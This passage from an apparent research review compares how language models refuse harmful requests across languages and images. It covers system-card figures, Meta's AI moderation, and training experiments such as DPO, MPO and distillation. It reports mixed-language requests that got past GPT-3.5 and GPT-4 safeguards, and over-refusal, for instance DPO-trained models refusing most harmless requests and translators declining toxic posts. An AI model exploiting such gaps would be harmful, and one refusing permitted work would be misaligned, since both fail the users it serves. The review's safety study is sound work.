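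The models also differ in how they organise these signals. Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, broke activations in Llama, Qwen and Gemma into thousands of simpler features. They looked for safety features, which predicted harmful or harmless answers, and language features, which identified the language of the request. The two kinds of feature pointed in similar directions in the later layers of Llama and Qwen, but stayed largely separate in Gemma. Where the directions were similar, changing the safety features could also make the answer less fluent or switch it into another language. This might help explain why Gemma nearly always refused harmful requests once the repair had raised their scores, while Llama and Qwen often didn't. Three models are too few to establish the link.

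A single score is a simplification even in English. *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* found one main factor behind refusal and several smaller ones related to matters such as fiction and role-play. A repair that adjusts only the main factor could leave the smaller ones uncorrected in a low-resource language. A developer would therefore need to test the repaired model in each language on many kinds of request, including harmless ones that sound harmful.

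## Observations of deployed language models

Small open models had the lowest refusal rates in laboratory tests. Most people instead use commercial assistants, which run on larger models and have extra instructions and filters. The main evidence on whether these assistants have the same gaps comes from the "system cards" that developers publish to describe how they tested each major model.

### One figure for seven languages

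Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, describes tests of refusal in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. Testers gave the model harmful and harmless requests in 16 policy areas. They measured how often it gave no help with the harmful requests and how often it refused the harmless ones. Anthropic pools the results, so each figure below covers all seven languages.

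| Model | Harmless responses to harmful requests, API | The same, claude.ai | Harmless requests refused, API | The same, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

The model received no standing instructions when accessed through the API, the interface that other companies' software uses. On claude.ai, Anthropic's own chat site, it received the site's usual instructions, some of which concern safety. Neither setting included the real-time monitoring that Anthropic adds to the finished product.

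A pooled rate close to 100% limits how large a gap between languages can be. If Anthropic used the same number of requests in each language and all of Fable 5.1's failures were in Hindi, its harmless response rate in Hindi would have been 96.7% on claude.ai and 62.7% on the API. So unless Hindi made up a very small share of the test, Fable 5.1 on claude.ai cannot have had a gap in Hindi like those in the small open models. On the API, it could have had a large gap. The API figures also don't show whether the site's instructions help as much in Hindi as in English, which matters to any company that builds a Hindi service on the API.

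More direct evidence comes from *Section 8*, an unofficial summary of the card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. That model responded harmlessly to 97.84% of harmful requests, with little difference across seven languages.

Fable 5.1 did worse than Opus 5 on the API mostly because of requests about illegal drugs. It tended to refuse the explicit request but then give related practical details, as two open models had in the government institutes' joint test. Anthropic graded strictly, counting many answers as failures even though they discouraged drug use.

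Anthropic has since released two newer models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, gives overall results without breaking them down by language. Opus 5.5 rarely refused harmless requests, and its harmless response rate was slightly below that of Opus 5, again mainly because of its responses about illegal drugs. Claude Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists better vision among the improvements.

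OpenAI's safe-completion rates for GPT-6 Astra come from different requests and different rules, so they can't be compared with these figures.

### Languages and forms missing from the tests

None of Anthropic's seven languages is low-resource. The list leaves out Amharic, Burmese, Swahili and Yoruba, in which small models refused far less often than in English. It also leaves out Spanish, Portuguese and Bengali, which each have hundreds of millions of speakers.

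The safeguards chapter of the Fable 5.1 card has no section on requests that contain images, mix languages or use romanised text. Anthropic's results therefore address only part of the prediction that models refuse less often in lower-resource languages, and they don't test the predictions about mixed-language text and memes.

Language coverage used to be narrower in at least one case, when Anthropic ran the abridged tests in its *Claude 4.1 System Card* only in English.

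Anthropic labels its single-message results on child safety and on suicide and self-harm as covering all tested languages, but does not label its results for longer conversations this way, and the model did much worse in those. On the API, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 99.3% of single messages that might indicate a risk of suicide or self-harm, but behaved appropriately throughout only 60% (±14 points) of longer conversations on the subject. The instructions on claude.ai raised the 60% figure to 94%. A model that stops responding appropriately to a risk after several messages in English might do so sooner in a language it handles less well, and single-message tests would miss this.

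Anthropic also acknowledges that the quality of Claude's output varies by language, and it tests multilingual ability in a separate chapter. The most useful addition would be refusal rates for the same languages, so that a developer could look for languages in which the model answers competently but rarely refuses.

### Tests by people outside the companies

*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* cites a 2025 study by Song and colleagues that found large gaps in the safeguards of older commercial models. Requests that mixed languages got past GPT-3.5's safeguards up to 67% of the time and GPT-4's up to 40%. The researchers were trying to defeat the safeguards, so these rates are a poor guide to how the models handle bilingual people's normal writing. OpenAI has also replaced both models several times.

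*AfriGuard* is a better guide to current products. It found that two recent commercial models were only slightly less safe in African languages than in English. Together with Anthropic's figures, this suggests that the very large gaps between languages in ordinary text are mostly a problem of small or older models, though the evidence covers only a few products.

Inuwa-Dutse published the examples of dangerous product advice in Hausa, which tens of millions of people speak in Nigeria and Niger, in 2025. The examples also included culturally inappropriate content that could amplify hate speech. The review describes the model as "deployed in Hausa" and elsewhere identifies it as GPT-OSS-20B, an open model that anyone can download. The case is therefore evidence about that model, which some services may use, not about ChatGPT. The review gives no rate, so the examples could be typical or rare.

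The model probably gave bad advice because its Hausa was poor. In *AfriGuard*, the same model scored very low on language quality in African languages, including Hausa. A model that can barely write a language is also likely to misunderstand questions about products sold where people speak it.

Tests like Anthropic's would miss this failure even if they included Hausa, because the test for harmless requests counts only refusals. A model that answered an innocent question with dangerous advice would pass. To catch such answers, developers need people who know the products to check whether the advice is correct.

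### Meta's language models as moderators

In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would move moderation on its apps to more advanced AI systems over the next few years. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that these systems are built on large language models. According to heise online, Meta first used Google's Gemini, then told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. Meta trained the language models partly on human reviewers' past decisions about appeals.

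Meta has moved content review to AI quickly. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) relayed an Axios report that AI was already doing half of content review by June and would do more by the end of the year. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* instead gives the 90% as the share of human review requests that language models would handle for some types of content by the end of the year, which need not mean replacing 90% of the staff. The Financial Times reported that Meta expected to save billions of dollars a year, but the company disputes that cost is the reason and points to quality.

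Meta says its new systems cover the languages of 98% of people online. That figure counts people rather than languages, and many people speak more than one, so someone who speaks Quechua and Spanish could count as covered because of Spanish alone. Even if the figure included only people covered in every language they speak, the remaining 2% would be 120 million people, assuming six billion are online. Coverage also doesn't measure accuracy, since a language model will classify a post in almost any language, including languages it handles poorly.

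Meta also says the systems understand regional code words, slang and the changing meanings of emoji, which are exactly the things that defeated older classifiers. Its example is a fake shopping site, which the software caught because a real company's logo appeared beside unusually low prices and a suspicious web address. This is a good catch, but it involves no slang and no particular language. The other early results that Meta published are about fraud, impersonation and sexual solicitation:

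- The systems found 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details that no review team had caught.
- User reports of accounts impersonating the most imitated celebrities fell by over 80%.
- The systems caught twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as reviewers did, with over 60% fewer mistakes.

None of these results concerns hate speech, and Meta did not break any of them down by language. Scams have much the same aim everywhere, so software that detects them well in many languages could still misclassify insults in most of those languages.

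### Fewer mistakes on average, more in some languages

Meta employees told the Guardian in November 2026 that Meta's moderation AI had poor judgement outside English and often removed posts that broke no rule. According to Harrison Dupré, some moderation teams had shrunk to half their former size, and one employee who tried to raise a problem with certain teams found that they no longer existed. The employees also said that users found it harder to get mistakes corrected. Meta replied that the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more violations, and that users could still appeal.

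An invented example shows how both accounts could be true. People and AI each decide 10,000 cases:

| Language of the post | Decisions | Mistakes by people | Mistakes by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| English and other well-covered languages | 9,000 | 900 | 720 |
| All other languages | 1,000 | 100 | 150 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,000 | 870 |

The AI makes 13% fewer mistakes overall but 50% more in the less-covered languages. An employee who works on those languages would see moderation get worse while the company's average improved. Meta hasn't published the figures that would show whether this is happening.

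The two sides may also be judging the systems against different standards. Meta compares AI decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers before deploying a system. Employees see the results after deployment, including mistakes that nobody is left to correct. The quality of human review probably also varies by language. A language model could do better than reviewers who judged posts in a dialect they didn't know, or from a bad translation, and still often be wrong.

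It is reasonable to discount the employees' accounts somewhat, because the Guardian's sources are a few insiders speaking during heavy job cuts, they mostly see the cases that go wrong, and they gave no error rates. But they are among the few people who can see how the systems handle individual posts, and their description matches a weakness that researchers have measured in other language models. For instance, GPT-4o's verdicts on memes matched American verdicts more closely than Indian ones, even in Hindi.

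Outside counts are also inconclusive. Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). That is about six times as many per month. But the group can only count cases it learns about, and more people may have reported theirs as it became better known. The 2026 count also includes almost three months before Meta's announcement, and the published totals don't show the users' languages. The 2026 audit in Myanmar overlapped with the rollout, but it did not compare the old and new systems.

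APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, a commentary from a network of digital rights groups, argues that the staff cuts will do most harm in places with weak institutions and a history of online abuse turning into violence. It cites X, where researchers found more hate speech after the company cut its safety staff in 2022. X also changed owners and restored banned accounts at that time, so the rise cannot be attributed to the cuts alone.

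Most complaints about Meta concern over-enforcement, whereas Anthropic reports almost no over-refusal. The difference is less surprising given that Anthropic's harmless test requests are meant to be clearly acceptable, while Meta's systems have to classify sarcastic and ambiguous posts by people who may be quoting an insult to condemn it. An assistant that had to classify the same posts might make the same mistakes.

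### What Meta's own error rates leave out

Meta reports in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content posted on Facebook and Instagram worldwide. The figure covers late 2025, before the main rollout of the new systems, so it is more useful as a baseline than as an evaluation of them.

As with the 77% figure for Arabic, the rate depends on the denominator. Meta divides its wrongful removals by all posts, most of which nobody would consider removing, rather than by the posts it removed. People posted hundreds of billions of items in the quarter Meta first measured. For 200 billion items, a rate of 0.1% would mean 200 million wrongful removals. The rate is also almost useless for judging moderation in small languages. If a language accounted for one post in 2,000, wrongly removing every post in it would add only 0.05 percentage points to the worldwide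 rate.

Meta labels samples of what people view to estimate how much harmful content stays up. These estimates depend on who does the labelling. Nudity and sexual activity on Instagram appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025, but Meta attributes the increase to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work.

Starting with its next reports, Meta will also use AI tools to help with this measurement. If the measuring tool and the moderating system both fail to recognise a slur in Oromo, posts containing it will stay up and the estimate will not count them. Researchers who use model judges to grade refusals face the same problem, and some have native speakers check a sample of the grades. Meta could do the same for each language and publish how often its AI tools and native speakers disagree.

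## Training experiments: what spreads refusal to new languages and images

Platforms that replaced separate classifiers with one multilingual model were relying on cross-lingual transfer from English. An AI developer could rely on the same transfer by training refusal only in English. Researchers can test whether this works by training several copies of one model on different data and giving each copy the same harmful requests.

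Most of these experiments report the share of harmful requests that received a harmful answer, which is not the same as 100% minus the refusal rate.

### How DPO teaches a model to refuse

Many of the experiments use DPO, which learns from pairs of answers to the same request, one marked as better. Training repeats four steps:

1. Calculate how probable the model makes each answer, and how probable the frozen copy of the original model makes it.
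2. Divide the model's probability by the copy's and take the logarithm. A positive result means that the answer has become more probable since training began.
3. Subtract the worse answer's result from the better answer's. The difference is the margin.
4. Adjust the model's weights slightly to increase the margin.

The quantity that training tries to reduce is

loss = −log σ(β × margin)

where σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how quickly the adjustments shrink as the margin grows.

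In an invented example, the frozen copy assigns a probability of 2% to the refusal and 8% to the harmful answer. The model starts out identical to the copy, so the margin is 0 and the loss is 0.693. After some training, the model assigns 4% to each answer. The refusal has doubled in probability and the harmful answer has halved, so the margin is log 2 − log ½ = 1.39. With β at 0.1, the loss is now 0.626.

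This calculation doesn't include harmless requests, so if every preferred answer in the data is a refusal, a model can reduce the loss by becoming more likely to refuse everything.

### English alone or twelve languages

Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) test English-only training most directly, in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*. They built RefusEU, a set of harmful requests in 12 European languages, each paired with a preferred refusal and a rejected harmful reply. They then used DPO to train two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, from which other people had already removed refusal. This let them measure how well each set of examples restored it.

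The test had 1,400 harmful requests per language. The table shows the percentage that received harmful answers. Krasnodębska and colleagues class English, French, German, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish as high-resource, and Czech, Latvian, Lithuanian, Polish, Slovak and Slovenian as low-resource.

| Training data | Pairs | 8B, high-resource | 8B, low-resource | 70B, high-resource | 70B, low-resource |
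|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (refusal removed) | 0 | 59.77% | 58.99% | 67.17% | 68.69% |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.76% | 3.29% | 1.17% | 9.06% |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 2.56% | 3.85% | 0.59% | 5.18% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.36% | 2.89% | 1.17% | 2.86% |
| All 12 languages equally | 34,668 | 1.06% | 5.98% | 0.17% | 0.77% |
| Meta's original model | | 2.02% | 18.49% | 1.61% | 4.42% |

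Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that English-only training is not enough and that the balanced mix of 12 languages was the safest for both models. The larger model's results support these conclusions. In low-resource languages, it gave almost 12 times as many harmful answers after English-only training as after training on the balanced mix, and about twice as many as Meta's original model.

In the smaller model, by contrast, the balanced mix produced the highest rate of harmful answers of the four mixes (3.52% over all 12 languages), while English-only training produced 2.52%. English-only training also made the model far safer than Meta's original in low-resource languages.

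Even for the larger model, the number of languages may not explain the difference, because the balanced mix had 12 times as many training pairs as the English-only set. A fairer comparison would spread 2,889 pairs over the 12 languages.

The researchers also trained the smaller model on one language at a time, which avoids this problem because each language has the same number of pairs. English was the best single language to train on. For Latvian, Lithuanian, Polish and Slovak, training in English worked better than training in the language itself. The model gave harmful answers to 8.07% of Latvian requests after training only in Latvian, and to 6.16% after training only in English. After the Latvian training, it also still gave harmful answers to 35% of the English requests.

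English-only training may have worked so well partly because the smaller model often stopped answering in the user's language. After that training, it answered requests in low-resource languages in the right language only 47.3% of the time, and Slovak requests only 23.4%. A refusal in English is still safe, but a Slovak speaker may not understand it. The larger model almost always replied in the right language, so it had to refuse in Slovak or Latvian.

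RefusEU also can't show whether the models became too cautious, because all its preferred answers are refusals and the researchers did not test over-refusal. They gave the models 50 ordinary writing tasks per language, such as rephrasing a sentence, and had another model score how correctly each task was done. The larger model's average score in low-resource languages fell from 4.15 out of 5 to 3.31 after balanced training and 3.48 after English-only training. Balanced training, which best prevented harmful answers, therefore also lowered these scores the most. The drop may be partly due to unnecessary refusals or to worse writing.

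### Why harmless examples matter

An experiment on Singlish shows how large the over-refusal problem can be. *Safe at the Margins* trained SEA-Lion, a version of Llama adapted to Southeast Asian languages, on requests built around real posts from Singaporean forums. It compared training on example answers, DPO, and Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO). KTO learns from single answers marked good or bad, so it doesn't need the paired answers that DPO uses.

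| Training | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Toxic replies to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3% | 0.2% | 50.5% |
| Example answers | 98.5% | 1.2% | 9.8% |
| DPO | 92.7% | 69.4% | 7.4% |
| Example answers, then DPO | 99.4% | 24.0% | 8.1% |
| Example answers, then KTO | 99.6% | 1.0% | 8.7% |
| Example answers, then KTO on harmful requests only | 99.3% | 30.6% | 8.4% |

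DPO alone made the model refuse more than two-thirds of harmless requests, mainly because of the training data. The researchers had pairs of answers only for harmful requests, so DPO never used the harmless requests, whereas KTO used both. When they restricted KTO to harmful requests too, its over-refusal rate rose from 1.0% to 30.6%.

Toxic replies fell from 50.5% to 8.7%, a reduction of 83%, not the 99% reduction in toxicity reported in the paper's abstract. Since the model refused 99.6% of the harmful requests, nearly all of the remaining toxic replies must also have counted as refusals. They may have repeated an insult from the request while declining to help.

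Neuwinger and colleagues included harmless requests from the start. They trained several small models on refusals and helpful answers in 44 languages, mixed with general instructions, and then applied DPO to pairs of the models' own answers. The table shows results before training, after training on the example answers, and after DPO. The harmless requests closely resemble harmful ones.

| Model | Harmful answers | Harmless requests refused | Maths problems solved |
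|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9%, 1.7%, 2.0% | 4.5%, 14.1%, 5.3% | 84.0%, 67.9%, 68.5% |
| Apertus 8B | 10.3%, 3.0%, 1.4% | 10.3%, 13.4%, 6.3% | 63.3%, 50.3%, 51.4% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5%, 4.3%, 2.9% | 2.7%, 28.4%, 19.8% | 83.0%, 75.6%, 76.2% |

DPO reduced over-refusal here, so the method does not necessarily make a model too cautious. But Olmo still refused seven times as many harmless requests as before training. Llama nearly recovered, but its refusal rate on OR-Bench, a separate test of over-refusal, rose from 4.6% to 24.8%. The researchers' judge considered about a fifth of OR-Bench's requests harmful, so some of those refusals were probably right.

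The models also became clearly worse at maths, perhaps because the general instructions in the mix were low quality. A developer with better data might avoid some of this decline.

### Native speakers' examples and translated ones

In *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) paid native speakers of eight languages to write roughly 900 harmful requests in each language, to collect harms that translation from English would miss. The writers marked each request as global if people anywhere would recognise the harm, or local if recognising it takes knowledge of a culture or its history. One local example is a Filipino question that assumes the Badjao, an indigenous people of the Philippines, should not receive an education.

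The team used a sample of these requests to generate training data in six of the languages, and trained copies of Aya 23, an 8-billion-parameter model, on global harms, local harms or both. After training on example answers followed by DPO, the models gave harmful answers to the following shares of requests:

| Harms in the training data | Global requests | Local requests |
|---|---|---|
| Global only | 12.2% | 10.7% |
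| Local only | 8.0% | 7.6% |
| Both | 12.9% | 10.6% |

Training on global harms alone reduced harmful answers to local requests by 59%, so a model can learn something about local harms from general examples. Surprisingly, training on local harms alone worked best against both local and global harms. Aakanksha and colleagues have no firm explanation, and the advantage was much smaller when they trained on example answers without DPO.

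GPT-4 graded these answers and missed many harmful ones. On a sample that people also graded, it found harm in 14.4% of the answers from the model trained on both kinds, while native speakers found it in 30.5%. By either count, training roughly halved the rate. The comparison between global and local training is less certain, because GPT-4 may be particularly bad at recognising local harms. In French, harmful answers to local requests increased after training, which the averages don't show.

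The Hindi results also can't show whether training improves refusal of romanised Hindi. The writers typed their requests in Latin letters, as many Hindi speakers do online, but the team converted them to Devanagari before using them.

Neuwinger and colleagues provide further evidence for using local examples. They compared requests that named real local groups or events with otherwise similar generic ones. Both versions led to harmful answers about equally often, but fewer than half of the harmful behaviours that either one produced appeared with both. A developer who trained and tested only on generic requests would miss many of the failures.

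Better translation can also help. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* reports that Paul and colleagues (2025) used a large language model to translate preference data into Hindi, then filtered out poor translations. Training on 40,000 filtered examples worked as well as or better than training on 200,000 unfiltered ones. The review presents this as a result about alignment in general and gives no refusal rates. Filtering also can't add examples of local harms missing from the English data.

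### Using English as a target

In *MPO*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to copy the strength of a model's English refusals to other languages, instead of copying its English examples. They measured how strongly a model prefers a safe reply to an unsafe one by averaging the log probability of each reply's tokens and subtracting the unsafe reply's average from the safe one's. In Llama 3.1 8B, this gap was 1.58 in English but only 0.05 in Swahili and 0.04 in Bengali.

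Their method, multilingual reward gap optimisation (MPO), trains the model to reduce

(β × gap in the other language − original gap in English)²

while keeping its internal activations for English requests nearly unchanged. An ordinary DPO pair only indicates which reply is better. MPO also uses English to set how much more probable the better reply should be.

The team translated 100 English pairs into six languages and used the same data for every method. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that Llama did not properly refuse. The average covers English, Chinese, Korean, Arabic, Bengali and Swahili, and the last column comes from a separate test with several languages in each request.

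| Training | English | Bengali | Swahili | Average | Mixed languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.60% | 49.52% | 37.78% | 31.91% | 18.10% |
| DPO | 6.35% | 22.86% | 37.14% | 14.65% | 5.71% |
| MPO | 2.22% | 12.38% | 10.79% | 5.98% | 1.59% |

DPO made almost no difference in Swahili, while MPO reduced failures by more than two-thirds. Zhao and colleagues attribute DPO's result to machine translation errors, which can distort its training because it learns directly from the translated pairs. MPO also uses those pairs, but takes its training target from the original English pair. Both methods reduced failures on mixed-language requests, although each training example was in a single language. This suggests developers may not need separate examples for every mixture.

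English is not always the best target language. Qwen2.5 was trained on large amounts of both English and Chinese, and it did better with Chinese as the target. Using Swahili as the target for Llama raised its average failure rate to 44.50%, because the model learned to imitate its weakest refusals.

MPO also doesn't help in every language. When *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) tested it on a much smaller Llama model, unsafe answers fell in seven of eight languages but rose in Hebrew, from 109 to 135 out of 313. The paper's own method edits selected weights directly and, like the calibrated repair that Aziz and colleagues applied to activations, needs no retraining. It didn't reduce unsafe answers in Hebrew either.

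Some methods avoid the expense of collecting safe and unsafe replies in each language. *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds a multilingual consistency loss to ordinary safety training. This loss trains the model so that the same request produces activations pointing in the same direction in different languages. The method requires translated requests but no answers in the other languages. *LASA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues) also tries to tie refusal to middle-layer activations, which depend more on a request's meaning than on its language.

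### When copying a safer model backfires

A developer can also train a small "student" model on the answers of a safer "teacher", a method known as distillation. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, gave OpenAI's o1-mini about 28,000 harmful requests in ten languages and trained three open models on its replies. In a different test, the teacher gave harmful answers to only 3.1% of requests, but none of the students became safer:

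- **Gemma 2 2B:** harmful answers rose from 5.0% to 21.6%.
- **Qwen3 8B:** they rose from 5.7% to 8.3%.
- **Llama 3 8B:** they rose from 12.5% to 13.9%, which was not statistically significant.

Zhang and colleagues propose three causes that may have reinforced one another. They think the most important is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a narrow new task erases some of what a model had learned, in this case how to refuse. All three students also became worse at maths, which fits this explanation. The students may also have copied and magnified the teacher's occasional failures.

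The third proposed cause is that many of the teacher's safe replies weren't plain refusals. A model judge classed 57% of them as simple refusals and 33% as "boundary" replies, which carefully discussed a sensitive subject, such as a controversial historical event, while avoiding dangerous content. A small student may learn from such replies to engage with harmful requests without learning where to stop.

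When Zhang and colleagues removed the boundary replies, two of the models gave harmful answers less often. This suggests that the boundary replies contributed to the harmful answers, though they describe the experiment as preliminary.

Plain refusals are easier for a small model to copy, but the boundary replies are often more useful to people with a legitimate question. Training only on plain refusals could therefore increase over-refusal, which the main results did not measure. Meta's Arabic classifiers had a related problem when they learned from wrong labels by reviewers who misread dialects. In this experiment, the teacher's answers were mostly safe, but training on them still didn't make the students safer.

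### Training with pictures

The meme experiments suggested that vision-language models refuse less often when a request includes a picture because they learned to refuse mainly from text. If so, refusal training should include pictures. In *One Anchor for All*, Shi, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained three models on English requests with images and tested them in ten languages. The harm was mainly in the picture in some test items and mainly in the text in others.

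The researchers compared ordinary training, which adjusts all of a model's weights, with a method that adjusts about 0.03% of them. To choose which weights to adjust, they looked for neurons (small computing units inside the model) that were especially active for harmful inputs, whether the harm was in the picture or the text. They kept the neurons they found in both English and at least one other language. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers across all ten languages.

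| Model | Location of the harm | Before training | All weights adjusted | Selected weights adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | Picture | 30.08% | 8.06% | 4.92% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Text | 29.30% | 6.91% | 5.63% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | Picture | 23.61% | 13.49% | 5.71% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | Text | 16.21% | 7.11% | 2.89% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | Picture | 30.71% | 17.66% | 10.04% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | Text | 19.57% | 9.26% | 6.91% |

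English image training clearly carried over to the other languages. With selected weights, it also did better on average than multilingual consistency training, which used examples in six languages. However, the researchers used requests in five other languages to choose the neurons, so the method did not rely purely on English.

Training made Gemma refuse more harmless requests but barely changed Qwen's refusals. Of 218 harmless requests with pictures, Gemma refused 4 before training, 19 after ordinary training and 20 after the selective method. Qwen refused 15, 15 and 14, respectively. These were general questions about images, so the results don't show how the models would treat a harmless question about a hateful meme.

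Shi and colleagues did not train a comparison model on text alone, so they can't show how much the training pictures contributed. The closest comparison is with ESCO, an earlier method that turns the picture into a written description and relies on the model's existing refusal of text. In six languages, ESCO reduced the rate of harmful answers to requests with harmful pictures from 29.83% to 18.06% in Gemma and from 27.71% to 22.88% in Qwen, but only from 24.01% to 23.94% in Llama. In MemeSafetyBench, describing the meme first also restored only some of the lost refusals. Relying on existing text refusal therefore seems to be an unreliable substitute for training with pictures, although better text training might make it more useful.

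The tests also leave open what would happen with memes. They separate harm in the picture from harm in the text, but in the hardest memes the picture and caption are each harmless and only the combination is harmful. A model that learned to refuse when either one is harmful could still miss these memes.

### Which assumptions about transfer held

Training only on English examples greatly reduced harmful answers in all 11 of RefusEU's other languages. The training transferred better than one might expect from the platforms' record, which supports the view that language models share more between languages than separate classifiers could.

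English examples may not help enough, and they may not always help. After English-only training, the larger Llama still gave harmful answers to 19.80% of Slovenian requests. When Shi and colleagues adjusted all of Qwen's weights using English data, the share of Javanese text requests that got harmful answers rose from 5.71% to 8.57%, although it fell in English and Chinese. The increase was only about nine answers, but Javanese was one of just two languages in that part of the test with relatively little online text.

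Refusal training in a closely related language often worked no better than training in English. For example, the smaller Llama gave harmful answers to 3.88% of Polish requests after training in Czech, compared with 2.04% after training in English.

Training in several languages seems to make transfer more reliable. Neuwinger and colleagues found that languages absent from their 44-language training set improved almost as much as those in it. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) also reports gains in low-resource languages outside its training set, which included only four of the ten languages tested. Developers may therefore not need refusal examples in every language, but they still have to test each language with both harmful and harmless requests to find exceptions such as Hebrew and Javanese.

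## Trials of filters, translation, image matching and local reviewers

Platforms have always used other methods alongside classifiers, including translation, lists of blocked words, banks of known images, local reviewers and reports from users. Developers can add most of these to an assistant without retraining it.

### Translating a request before screening it

English classifiers usually have the best training data, so a developer could translate every request into English and screen the translation. Lien and Vishwanath found a problem with this on Facebook, where translation changed which posts readers objected to. Bell and colleagues (2025), in *Translate, then Detect*, tested the idea for Meta on posts and comments in 17 languages that people had labelled toxic or harmless.

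In 16 of the languages, they compared this method with classifiers that read the original text but had not been trained on the same dataset. A company without labelled data of its own is usually in this position. Translation did better in 13. For eight of the 16 languages, the table shows the AUC of the best version of each method and the number of documents in that language in a large collection of web text.

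| Language | Web documents | Original text | English translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 605 million | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| German | 428 million | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Turkish | 89 million | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| Arabic | 58 million | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Ukrainian | 48 million | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Thai | 36 million | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Tamil | 5 million | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Malayalam | 3 million | 0.38 | 0.45 |

An AUC below 0.5 is worse than guessing, because it means harmless posts tended to get higher toxicity scores than toxic ones. Four of the 13 wins (Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu) had AUCs below 0.5. All four came from one dataset of Indian languages, and both methods also scored below 0.5 on its Hindi posts. The dataset's labels may be faulty, or the classifiers may have failed on it completely. Either way, these four wins are not evidence that translation works.

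Excluding the six languages that scored below 0.5, translation won in nine of the remaining ten, and all ten have more than 35 million web documents. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* presents the study as good news for low-resource languages, but most of the convincing results are in languages with plenty of text. The exception is Amharic, which has only 280,000 documents, where translation scored 0.99 and a classifier trained on similar Amharic data scored 0.88. This result is surprising because the translator, Llama 3.1 8B, did very badly on language quality in *AfriGuard*, so it needs repeating.

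Bell and colleagues also found that translation helped more in languages with more text and better translation software. Relying on translation could therefore widen the gap between languages.

Some translation models also refused to translate posts. Llama's refusal training sometimes led it to decline toxic posts, which are the ones a classifier has to catch. Further training on translation examples lowered the refusal rate in every language, and the retrained model translated every post in a sample that people checked. But detection improved mostly in high-resource languages.

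The study used online comments, not requests to an assistant, but a guard model could work the same way. A developer might screen both the original request and its translation, and block the request if either looked harmful. This would catch more harm but add some delay and increase over-refusal. If each check wrongly blocked 2% of harmless requests, and their mistakes were unrelated, together they would block almost 4%.

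Translating requests before screening them is therefore worthwhile when they are plainly worded and in languages that software translates well, but it is a poor choice for slang and irony. In the experiment with memes from six languages, every model did worse with translated captions.

### Why translated training data can do harm

*LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a guard model that the Singapore government uses. The researchers tried to improve its performance on Tamil by having GPT-4o mini translate Singlish forum comments into Malay and Tamil. The table shows the model's F1 on three Tamil tests.

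| Training data | RabakBench | SGHateCheck | SGToxicGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singlish and some standard English (final version) | 66.5% | 64.5% | 71.5% |
| Singlish only | 50.9% | 45.6% | 30.0% |
| Singlish, with Malay and Tamil translations | 23.1% | 36.5% | 23.1% |
| Tamil translations only | 21.2% | 21.3% | 9.2% |

Adding English text improved the results in Tamil, but adding translated Tamil text made them worse. After reading some of the translations, the team suspected that GPT-4o mini's translations had often lost the toxicity or got the context wrong.

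This is compatible with the results for translation before screening. If software mistranslates an insult as a bland remark before screening, the classifier misses that one insult, but the same error in training data leaves the bland remark labeled "harmful", so the classifier learns to flag bland remarks in Tamil. Singlish slang is also unusually hard to translate.

Translated training data can work under better conditions. For *CultureGuard*, a team at the chipmaker NVIDIA began with standard English examples and used Google Translate. They then translated the results back into English and discarded any example that an English guard now judged differently. Average F1 over eight tests in nine languages rose in steps:

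- **English-only guard:** 64.2%
- **With translated data:** 81.7%
- **With names, customs and places adapted to each culture:** 82.8%
- **With further examples and stricter filtering:** 84.2%

Translation produced most of the gain, and cultural adaptation added only about one point, perhaps because the adaptation was shallow. A language model did the adapting without human involvement, and it sometimes returned the text unchanged.

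Several of the tests were translated too, which could favour a guard trained on translated text. But F1 also rose from 71.0% to 93.8% on harmful prompts that native speakers wrote. That test contained no harmless prompts, so it can't show whether the guard blocked more of those.

### Guard models built for a region

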